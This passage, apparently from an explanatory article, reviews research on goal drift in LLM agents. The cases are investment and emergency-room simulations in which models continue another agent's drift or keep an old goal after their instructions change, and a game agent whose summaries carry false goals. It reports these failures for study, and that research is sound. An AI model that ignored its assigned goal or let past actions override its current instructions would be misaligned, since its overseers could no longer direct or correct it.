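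In one published transcript, an agent's action was blocked by accident. The agent should have been minimising emissions, but it tried to spend half its budget on two oil companies, ExxonMobil and EOG, whose stocks it already held. Neither stock was for sale. Three other high-emission stocks with high growth forecasts were available, but the agent bought none of them and left about $10.6 million unspent. An agent pursuing only profit would have bought one. But this agent had described its plan as a compromise, so it may have had a mixed goal that ruled out the alternatives. This evidence also comes from only one step of one run.

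### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiment with newer models. They used a score that depends on what the fund owns at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

If all the money is invested, drift is the share in the wrong stocks. Every model except GPT-4o mini had essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit for lower emissions.

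The researchers then let each model take over after 30 steps in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (without thinking) generally made the drift worse over the next 10 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (with thinking) usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. So a model that would not drift by itself can continue another agent's drift.

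All the models took over from the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results may partly reflect quirks of that run. They also inherited its portfolio, so even an agent that makes every new purchase correctly will score badly until it sells what it received. The right comparison would be an agent with the same portfolio and an empty context, as in Arike and colleagues' experiment.

In another test, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal of low emissions for 32 steps and continued for 10 more after it should have switched to profit. The newer models that took over mostly recognised the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old environmental stocks. Keeping those stocks again looks more like an old routine than a new goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within 10 steps.

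Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini consistently followed its goal when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but not when the prompt was vaguer.

Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own history. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit, but Sonnet usually switched when thinking was enabled. The models nearly always followed one goal completely, so a model's history can sometimes completely override its current instruction. It is unclear whether the models that kept pursuing profit were copying their earlier actions or continuing as an agent that pursues profit.

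The blocked-action test could help distinguish copying from pursuing a goal. After a history of profitable oil purchases, the researchers could remove every oil stock and offer profitable, high-emission chemical stocks alongside clean ones. An agent that copies its past actions would try to buy oil again. An agent that had adopted profit as its goal would buy the chemical stocks, and one that followed the new instruction would buy the clean ones.

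Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, where agents decided the order in which to treat emergency room patients. Their instructions were to put insured patients first, but messages and patient deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues think drift was weaker because the task was simpler. It may also matter that an agent can correct a queue by sorting it once, whereas an agent managing a fund has to sell earlier purchases one by one.

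### What tool results and summaries change

In a verbatim loop, nearly all the new text comes from the model. An agent also receives tool results, messages and changes in its surroundings, which give it new evidence at every step. This input doesn't always break a loop. If the same command always returns the same error message, the command and the error can repeat just as a sentence does. New evidence also doesn't help if the agent fails to use it to correct a mistaken belief. In the failed vending machine run, the continuing fee was evidence that the business was still open, but Sonnet treated the fee as a crime and went on believing the business had closed.

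A verbatim loop should weaken when a summary replaces the wording it copies, but a goal can survive if the summary states it once. The Pokémon agent kept its recent actions in context, but replaced them with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries further every 1,000 turns. It also kept lists of its current goals.

The search for tea shows how this can go wrong. *Gemini 2.5* describes "context poisoning", in which false information about the game gets into the goals and summaries and can take a very long time to remove. The agent then pursues impossible goals and may repeat the same false statement. The search for tea came from Gemini's knowledge of the remake, not from repetition, though repetition may strengthen such a goal. In the second run, Zhang told the agent to disregard what it knew about the game and play as a newcomer, and the agent avoided several such errors.

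Shortening an agent's context may therefore stop repeated actions and errors without removing a mistaken goal. Developers would also have to correct the goal in the summary, and if the goal came from training, the agent might write it there again.
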